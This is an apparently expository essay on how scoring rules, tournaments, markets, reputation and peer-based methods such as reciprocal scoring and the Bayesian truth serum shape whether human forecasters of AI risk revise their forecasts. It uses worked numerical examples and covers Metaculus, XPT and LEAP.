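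Not every method of comparing forecasters gives the right forecast the best expected score. Serafini and colleagues examined the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists have used to rank earthquake forecasts as though they were bets against each other. They prove that it is improper with three or more forecasters. Suppose news has made 10% the right forecast, and one person says 10% while another still says 2%. Because of the outdated forecast, a third person who says anything between 10% and 18% will, on average, outscore the one who is right.

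Metaculus also has to allow for questions that end early. A question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve yes at any time, but can resolve no only at the deadline. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the days before the question resolved, people could improve their expected scores by starting near 100% and coming down later. Their high early forecasts would make up most of the average if someone landed soon, but only a small part of it if nobody did. To prevent this, Metaculus includes the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close in the average, each with a score of zero.

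Averaging a forecaster's score over a question's full planned run, even when it resolves early, keeps the rule proper but softens the penalty for missing fast progress. Suppose a question about an AI milestone is due to run for five years and resolves yes after one. A forecaster who said 5% throughout scores −332 for that year but only −66 on the question. Her final score looks like a modest error, although she was badly wrong every day until the milestone.

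Closing a question long before its outcome is known also weakens the incentive to revise. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlbacher noted that many of Metaculus's AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, and suggested judging them by time-averaged scores instead of the score at closing. Under either method, forecasters could not improve their scores by revising after a question closed.

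Metaculus measures a forecaster's coverage as the share of the time a question is open during which she has a forecast standing. Under the tournament rules that the site replaced in March 2024, her prize depended partly on her coverage. Under the current rules, days before her first forecast count as zero. Both systems encourage her to start early. But coverage doesn't measure whether she has kept up with the news, since one forecast made on the opening day and never looked at again gives her 100%.

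A forecaster can also score fairly well by copying the crowd's forecast whenever it changes, which adds nothing to the crowd's knowledge. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. It also uses a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one moment, usually when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. The spot score tests independent judgement more fairly, but it gives forecasters no reason to revise afterwards.

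### Paying for the improvement

With a time-averaged score, a stale forecast costs only the person who left it. The economist Robin Hanson designed a rule that lets someone else profit from correcting it. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a question with one current forecast that anybody can change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced:

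payment = b × [ln(new probability of the outcome) − ln(old probability of the outcome)]

The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of the payments. Suppose b is $100 and the current forecast is 10% when news arrives that justifies 60%. The first person to move the forecast to 60% gets $179 if the event happens and pays $81 if it doesn't, so she expects to make $75. If she moves it only to 35%, she expects to make $62 and leaves an expected $13 for whoever moves it the rest of the way. People who read the same news after the forecast reaches 60% can't expect to make anything from it.

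The sponsor doesn't pay more when many people take part, because the payments for moving the forecast from 10% to 35% and then to 60% add up to the payment for moving it straight from 10% to 60%. If the forecast starts at 10%, the sponsor can lose at most $230. Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that with few participants the rule acts as an ordinary scoring rule, so one attentive person is enough to keep the forecast current.

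Rewarding revisions in this way is expensive when the risk is rare. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who moves the forecast from 0.1% to 1% earns an expected $1.41. To make that revision worth $75 as well, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $5,300 and could owe about $37,000 if the event happened.

The rule gives people a reason to act quickly, but the evidence Hanson cites for betting markets is mostly about accuracy. Markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. The Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on American presidential elections, came closer than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. Prices of orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts. This result bears more on speed, because the prices must have included weather information that the official forecasts lacked. None of these results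 measures how long a price takes to adjust to news. The betting and financial data that Augenblick and colleagues studied suggest that even people with money at stake react too little to strong evidence.

Trading profit is a poor measure of how well someone forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test for AI forecasting programs, scores the programs' probabilities rather than their profits, because a trader can raise her profits by betting heavily on near-certain events whether or not she predicts well. To find the people who revise best, organisers would have to score each person's probabilities at each moment.

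### Prizes for rank

Organisers often use a proper score to award prizes to the highest-ranked forecasters, but the prize itself may not be proper. Suppose a tournament pays only the winner and one question remains. The forecaster in second place is behind by 0.2 in total Brier score. News has just raised the right probability from 10% to 60%, and the leader has raised their forecast to 60%.

If the runner-up also moves to 60%, she is certain to lose. Moving to 100% doesn't help, because she gains at most 0.16 on the leader. If she stays at 10%, she gains 0.35 if the event doesn't happen, which gives her a 40% chance of winning the tournament. She therefore has a good reason to ignore the news, even though she understands it. If she had been only 0.1 behind, her best choice would have been 100%, which wins with a probability of 60%.

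Contests can also make people overreact to what they alone know. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which forecasters share some information, each has a private clue, and whoever comes closest to the truth wins. With very many contestants, forecasters give their private clues more weight than they would in an honest forecast. A forecast far from the common starting point is less likely to be right, but fewer people share the prize for a correct one.

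Forecasters gain less by gambling when they are scored on many questions. The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters by their rank at the end of a season with over 100 questions, so one lucky guess would seldom have been enough to qualify.

Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. It describes this as essentially proper if there are enough independent questions, but questions about AI are often not independent. A tournament might have 20 questions that will all resolve yes if AI progress stays fast and no if it slows down. Suppose everyone, including our forecaster, thinks the chances are even. If she forecasts 50% like everyone else, her total is zero and she wins nothing. If she forecasts 80% on all 20, she has an even chance of a total of +940 and a large share of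 the money. If she is wrong, she wins nothing, the same as if she had forecast 50%.

Metaculus usually gives closely related questions less weight, which reduces this temptation. In a tournament about AI, the organisers would have to give less weight to most of the questions, including ones that look unrelated but depend on the same trend.

### The effort of looking again

A forecaster doesn't know which of her questions have had news until she checks them. Suppose she has 100 questions like the 100-day one, each with one important piece of news arriving at an unpredictable time, and each question takes five minutes to check. Checking them all weekly takes more than eight hours a week, and checking them monthly averages about two hours a week.

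If the forecaster checks weekly, she revises three or four days late on average, which adds about 0.009 to her Brier score per question. If she checks monthly, she revises about 15 days late, which adds 0.038. Checking weekly instead of monthly takes six more hours a week and improves her average score by about 0.03, or 0.06 on the doubled scale, which happens to match the difference Atanasov and colleagues found between frequent and infrequent revisers. That improvement is worthwhile for the panel, but an unpaid volunteer may reasonably decide to spend the six hours on something else.

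The scoring rule also influences how a forecaster with limited time divides it between questions. With Brier scores, she should leave the rare risks until last, because finding a tenfold increase in one of them improves her expected score so little. Organisers can correct this by multiplying the scores on those questions by a positive number fixed in advance, which keeps a proper rule proper. To make the rise from 0.1% to 1% count as much as the rise from 10% to 60%, they would need to multiply logarithmic scores by 53 and Brier scores by about 3,000. With the larger multiplier, if one rare event happened, it would outweigh thousands of ordinary questions, so the final ranking of forecasters would depend largely on luck.

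In Hanson's market, the sponsor can set the reward for effort directly by choosing the subsidy parameter, b. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that the expected profit from learning something is b multiplied by the amount of uncertainty it removes. If that profit is less than the trader's time is worth, nobody has a financial reason to do the work, and the market's forecast can become outdated like any other.

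### Reputation

Many people who publish forecasts of AI risk aren't in a tournament. They want readers to think well of their judgement, and readers see their revisions long before they see any outcomes.

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project. In each period she gets a new, imperfect reading of how good the project is. Abler managers get more precise readings. Observers can't see the readings, so they judge her ability from how she changes her investment.

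A numerical example shows how the incentive reverses. Suppose the uncertainty about the project's value starts with a variance of 1. The errors in an able manager's readings have a variance of 0.5, and those in a less able manager's have a variance of 2. If both revise correctly, these are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of their revisions:

| Revision | More able | Less able |
|---|---|---|
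| First | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Fifth | 0.14 | 0.22 |

An able manager revises more at first because her information is more reliable. She soon gets close to the truth and has little left to correct, while a less able manager is still making large changes. Observers therefore take a large early revision as a sign of ability and a large later one as a sign that the manager's earlier information was poor. Prendergast and Stole conclude that managers who care about their reputation will exaggerate their new information early on and later become unwilling to act on it.

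If forecasters of AI risk behave in the same way, newcomers will overreact to events and well-known commentators will stick to their published numbers. To others, a well-known commentator's reluctance to revise looks like psychological anchoring, but she privately knows that her number is out of date. Asking her to think harder would not reveal this, but an anonymous survey might.

The prediction depends on what readers believe about how able people learn. Valsecchi describes a later model, by Li, in which changing one's mind can signal ability, because the able expert's information improves faster between her first and second reports. Li's model may suit AI better than one in which the truth stays fixed and good forecasters soon find it. Still, Marcus's reaction to the later dates from Kokotajlo and Lifland shows that a change of mind can make forecasters less credible to some readers, though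 it didn't stop those two from revising again.

Concern about reputation can make even a single forecast less informative. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show that an expert who wants to seem well informed typically has reason to misreport what she has learned. Her audience allows for this, so she can credibly convey only part of what she has learned. Valsecchi explains that at best she can convey the direction of her information but not its strength. Readers would then learn that a specialist has become more worried about AI, but not whether her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 2 or 10.

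Experts may also wait for each other before revising their forecasts. In a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, also in Valsecchi's survey, good experts tend to see the same evidence, so an expert who makes the same mistake as her colleagues loses less of her reputation than one who errs alone. A forecaster who thinks a failed safety test justifies raising her estimate from 2% to 17% might therefore stay at 2% until somebody prominent raises theirs.

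Publishing people's average scores would weaken these motives, because refusing to revise would hurt a forecaster's record. This works for questions about next year's AI systems. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback on accuracy comes slowly for existential risks.

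## Scoring forecasts that will not be settled for decades

A scoring rule can reward a forecaster only after the outcome is known. For a forecast about a catastrophe by 2100, that could take more than seventy years, and most of today's forecasters will be dead by then. At 5% interest, a $100 prize payable in 2100 is worth less than $3 today.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay or collect a forecasting prize. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction. Her score matters to her only if humanity survives, and in that case her Brier penalty is the square of her forecast. She therefore does best by forecasting zero, even though the Brier score is normally proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

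Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecasters were right. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes this point about the XPT, in which specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 (0.996/0.97).

Researchers have therefore looked for something to score forecasts against before the outcome is known. Most of their proposals use other people's forecasts.

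### Predicting another group's median

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with good forecasting records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person is paid according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median, so the organisers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

A forecaster who knows only that the other group is skilled has to work out what skilled people would conclude. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people who can't communicate choose because each expects the others to choose it. This works if the forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy.

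But people can also settle on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because once all three people give it, none of them gains by changing it alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the contest always works hard, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

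The last assumption is doubtful for AI risk, since sceptics and worried forecasters still disagreed widely after the 2023 collaboration. A forecaster who has to match one of these groups must know which one, and can then repeat its familiar view without studying the question.

### The 2021 experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. In early June 2021, they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes. For each one, participants gave a best guess (their median) and four other percentiles to show their uncertainty. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and excluded some for failed attention checks and similar problems, leaving 1,284 people.

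In two of the groups, the five best forecasters each won $100. One of these groups competed to be closest to the actual outcomes, and the other to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers awarded the prizes by lottery. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower figures are better.

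| Group | Basis for prizes | People | Best guess only | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | Actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | Actual outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat the control group's. Their median times on the survey were 41 and 44 minutes, compared with 37 in the control group. When the researchers used all five percentiles, outcome scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring. That result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome. A forecaster would do best on it by entering the same number five times, which would misrepresent her uncertainty.

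The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match a skilled panel's forecasts as to match actual outcomes, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants that being accurate was the best way to match the superforecasters on the panel, and those superforecasters were competing for prizes based on outcomes. A panel forecasting events in 2100 can't compete for such prizes. Each participant also answered the survey only once, so the experiment didn't test whether reciprocal scoring makes people revise their forecasts.

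In a second study, Karger and colleagues used the method on questions that nobody could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 as things stood, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

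The teams agreed, but their forecasts were too low. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters thought there was only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, since a team can underestimate the total and correctly judge which policy would reduce it most. But two teams that read the same models can make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring would still reward them for matching each other.

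After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but on average they put the difference at only 15%. Seven of the 19 had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three thought they might know something the other team didn't.

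### A forecaster who is ahead of her peers

When forecasters are scored against another group's median, one who has better information than her peers can get a worse score by using it. Suppose her penalty is the squared distance from that median, and new evidence raises her own estimate of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 5%. If she expects the median to stay at 1%, she expects a penalty of 0.0016 for reporting 5% and none for reporting 1%, so she reports 1%.

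Everyone in both groups could also privately move to 5% while expecting the others to stay at 1%. They would then all report 1% and receive perfect scores, and the organisers would see complete agreement on 1% even though nobody believed it.

A forecaster who is scored against a peer's forecast may do best by reporting less than her own estimate, even if she doesn't think her peers are slow or biased. Suppose everyone starts at 1% and each forecaster privately runs a separate safety test, which has a 50% chance of failing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. If her test fails, her own estimate rises to 4.8%. She now thinks there is a 12% chance that another forecaster's test failed too, which would also put that person at 4.8%. Otherwise that person will be at about 0.6%. On average, she expects the other person's forecast to be only 1.1%, so she should report 1.1% if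 she is scored by squared distance from that forecast. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model doesn't have this problem, because it assumes that forecasters have no view before they receive their own evidence.

However, much of the important evidence about AI is public. If METR publishes an alarming result and the forecaster expects the other group to read it and move to 5%, her best report is also 5%. If she gives them a 70% chance of moving to 5% and a 30% chance of staying at 1%, her best report is 3.8%. She still revises by less than she believes she should, but by much more than if the evidence were private.

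Karger and colleagues recommend handling private evidence with large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But the team's median won't move unless whoever finds the article also persuades most of the others.

Organisers can also choose a reference group whose members work in different places and don't all follow the same few commentators. Such a group is less likely to share an error or to all keep an old forecast. After a major event, the organisers could send both groups the same briefing and ask everyone to forecast again on the same day. Each forecaster would then know that the others had at least seen the evidence. This wouldn't help if she expected them to dismiss it, so the organisers should avoid a reference group whose opinion is already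 well known.

### Predicting others in XPT

The XPT collected participants' own forecasts separately from their predictions of what others would say. The Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to those who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted others' forecasts well, and described this as a test of whether these skills are early signs of reliable long-range forecasting. A participant who had moved from 1% to 5% could report 5% as her own forecast and still predict that the others would say 1%, but no outcome would earn her a reward for the 5%.

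The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This does not necessarily show that they had the best judgement about the risks, or that the risks are probably low.

Forecasters can look good at predicting other people's forecasts just because they are in the majority. Suppose seven people in a group of ten put a risk at 1%, three put it at 20%, and all of them assume that everyone else agrees with them. The seven correctly predict the group's median and the three miss it by 19 percentage points, though none of them has any insight into other people. The result would be the same if the true risk were 20%. Something like this may have happened in XPT, where the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be.

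Someone can also predict a panel's forecast perfectly when the panel is wrong. XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the result AI went on to achieve at the Mathematical Olympiad. A participant who had predicted that figure exactly would have earned the best possible score for understanding her peers without learning anything about how AI would do at the Olympiad.

The correlation still has some value as evidence, because people who predict others well may have understood the arguments on both sides and still found the sceptical ones stronger. Researchers could test this by comparing how well sceptics and worried people predict each other's median forecast, since being in the majority wouldn't help either group do that.

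### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't penalise people for holding a minority view. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Part of her score depends on the accuracy of her prediction. The rest depends on whether her own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

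answer score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose people are asked whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 5%. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

The method relies on a person's own opinion being evidence of how common that opinion is. Someone who believes the answer is yes should expect more people to say yes than someone who believes the answer is no would. She will therefore expect yes to be more common than people predict on average, so saying yes is her best choice even if she expects most people to say no. A forecaster who has just revised from 1% to 5% can report the change without expecting a lower score for it.

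This result holds under several conditions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and revise them by Bayes' rule. Any two people must draw the same conclusions about the rest of the group if they share an opinion, and different conclusions if they don't. The group must be large enough that no single answer affects the shares, and each person must expect the others to be honest.

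Experts on AI risk may not meet the first condition. Suppose a worried forecaster expects 60% of the panel to say yes but thinks the others will predict 70%. She then expects to score ln(0.60/0.70), or −0.15, for saying yes and ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29, for saying no, so she has a reason to say no even if she believes the answer is yes. The method does seem to help in surveys on ordinary subjects, and Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found it made answers to online surveys more honest. But it can't show whether an honest answer is well informed.

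Predictions of other people's forecasts are also useful for pooling, even if nobody is paid for them. Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, studies pairs of forecasters who each give their own forecast and the one they expect from the other. In the earlier example, suppose two forecasters' tests both failed. Each says 4.8% and expects 1.1% from the other. If the organisers substitute 1.1% for the unknown starting probability in the formula for independent evidence, they get a pooled forecast of 19%, compared with the correct answer of 20%.

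Kong shows that, for two forecasters with independent evidence, these extra answers reduce the worst-case regret from at least 0.0225 to about 0.0026. Reciprocal scoring as Karger and colleagues designed it would have collected only the 1.1% from each person, so the organisers would never have seen the 4.8%, which reflects the new evidence.

### Correcting for an unreliable verdict

Surrogate scoring uses an ordinary scoring rule but replaces the missing outcome with a verdict based on other people's reports. The organisers then adjust the scores for the verdict's known error rate.

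Suppose a verdict on whether an event occurred is wrong 20% of the time in either direction, and a forecaster said 10%. Her Brier penalty should be 0.81 if the event occurred and 0.01 if it didn't. The organisers instead charge her 1.077 when the verdict is yes and pay her 0.257 when it is no. If the event didn't occur, her average penalty is

0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01

This is the penalty she would have received if the organisers had known the outcome. The same is true if the event did occur, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes, as she does under the Brier score.

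This works if the verdict is better than chance, the organisers know how often it is wrong in each direction, and its errors are independent of the forecaster's, given the outcome. Organisers would normally estimate the error rates from many similar questions, each with many answers. There are no such questions for AI catastrophe, and the people supplying the verdict would probably have read the same reports as the forecaster.

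Even with known error rates, the scores would be very noisy for a rare event. Suppose peers' reports correctly signal a coming catastrophe only 5% of the time and give a false alarm 1% of the time. To correct for these errors, the organisers would have to multiply the difference between a forecaster's two possible scores by 25, which is 1 divided by the gap between the two rates (0.04). Her total would then depend mostly on whether a false alarm occurred.

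### Markets that settle themselves

In a self-resolving market, traders take turns changing a shared forecast, as in Hanson's design. After each trade, the organisers close the market with some probability and score traders against the final forecast instead of the outcome. If the market closes at 5%, each earlier trader gets 5% of what she would have received if the event had happened, plus 95% of what she would have received if it hadn't. The last few traders get a fixed fee, because too few trades follow theirs to judge them by.

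Suppose the subsidy parameter is $100 and a trader moves the forecast from 1% to 5%. She makes $4.13 if the market closes at 5%, but loses $2.47 if later traders move it back to 1% before the close.

She should expect to make money if later traders learn from her trade and add evidence of their own. The final forecast will then reflect everything she knows and more. She expects the added evidence to leave her estimate unchanged on average, so her best guess at the final forecast is her current estimate, 5%. Under reciprocal scoring, by contrast, the other group never sees her forecast and can't learn from it.

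The argument assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, revise them by Bayes' rule, have evidence that is independent given the outcome, and trust one another to trade honestly. It also assumes that enough people are likely to trade after a trader who raises the market's estimate. If they ignore her trade because they think she is an alarmist, she loses money even if she is right. If everyone expects the market to return to 1%, nobody has a financial reason to move it.

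### Questions that a panel will settle

Unlike reciprocal scoring, which uses forecasts that people make at the same time, LEAP settles some questions by asking its own panel to vote later. A panel voting in 2030 will know what has happened by then, so a forecaster who revises before her colleagues can still be proved right.

In its first wave, in 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would then say each one best matched reality. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute at first reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

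Critics objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Two forecasters might both answer 30% for the slow scenario but hold different beliefs. One may be certain that 30% of panellists will choose it, because the evidence will be ambiguous. The other may think there is a 30% chance that all of them will choose it and a 70% chance that none will.

The difference matters most for improbable scenarios. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway, by mistake or because they read the description differently. The share she expects overall is 13.5% (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10%), nearly three times her probability.

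Critics also said that the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no suitable option. One of the survey's designers replied that the slow scenario would still be the best match for an even slower world, and that some people thought the progress it described had already been reached.

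By early December, the institute had accepted the point about probabilities and corrected its report and public summary. They now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute didn't need to change the data, but the 23% figure can't be used as the probability of rapid progress when calculating overall risk.

LEAP's later question about AGI avoided this problem by asking for the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. A majority will either agree or not, so organisers can score the forecasts with an ordinary proper scoring rule. But forecasters are still predicting the panel's opinion. The institute also plans to run its monthly surveys only through 2028, so it may have to call the panel back to settle questions about later years.

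### Short-run questions as a substitute

Organisers can instead score people on questions that close soon and give the best forecasters more influence over the estimate for 2100. A forecaster who changes her forecast when others don't then gets credit if she is right, whatever her peers think. But this helps only if accuracy over a year or two predicts accuracy over a century, and XPT has found no such link so far.

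XPT's short-run questions weren't well suited to settling the dispute, because the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give the same forecasts, they get the same scores, whichever of them is right about extinction. Most of the disagreement would have remained even if AGI had arrived. In a survey after the tournament, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to only 1% assuming AGI would exist by 2070. Organisers would learn more by scoring the few short-run questions on which the two sides disagree.

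Short-run questions can also show whether a reference group is too slow to be a good target. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, a forecaster who expected much faster progress than the rest of LEAP's panel would have scored badly under reciprocal scoring but well against the next model's result. If a group's median is often too low on questions like this, organisers should choose a different group for scoring forecasts about 2100.
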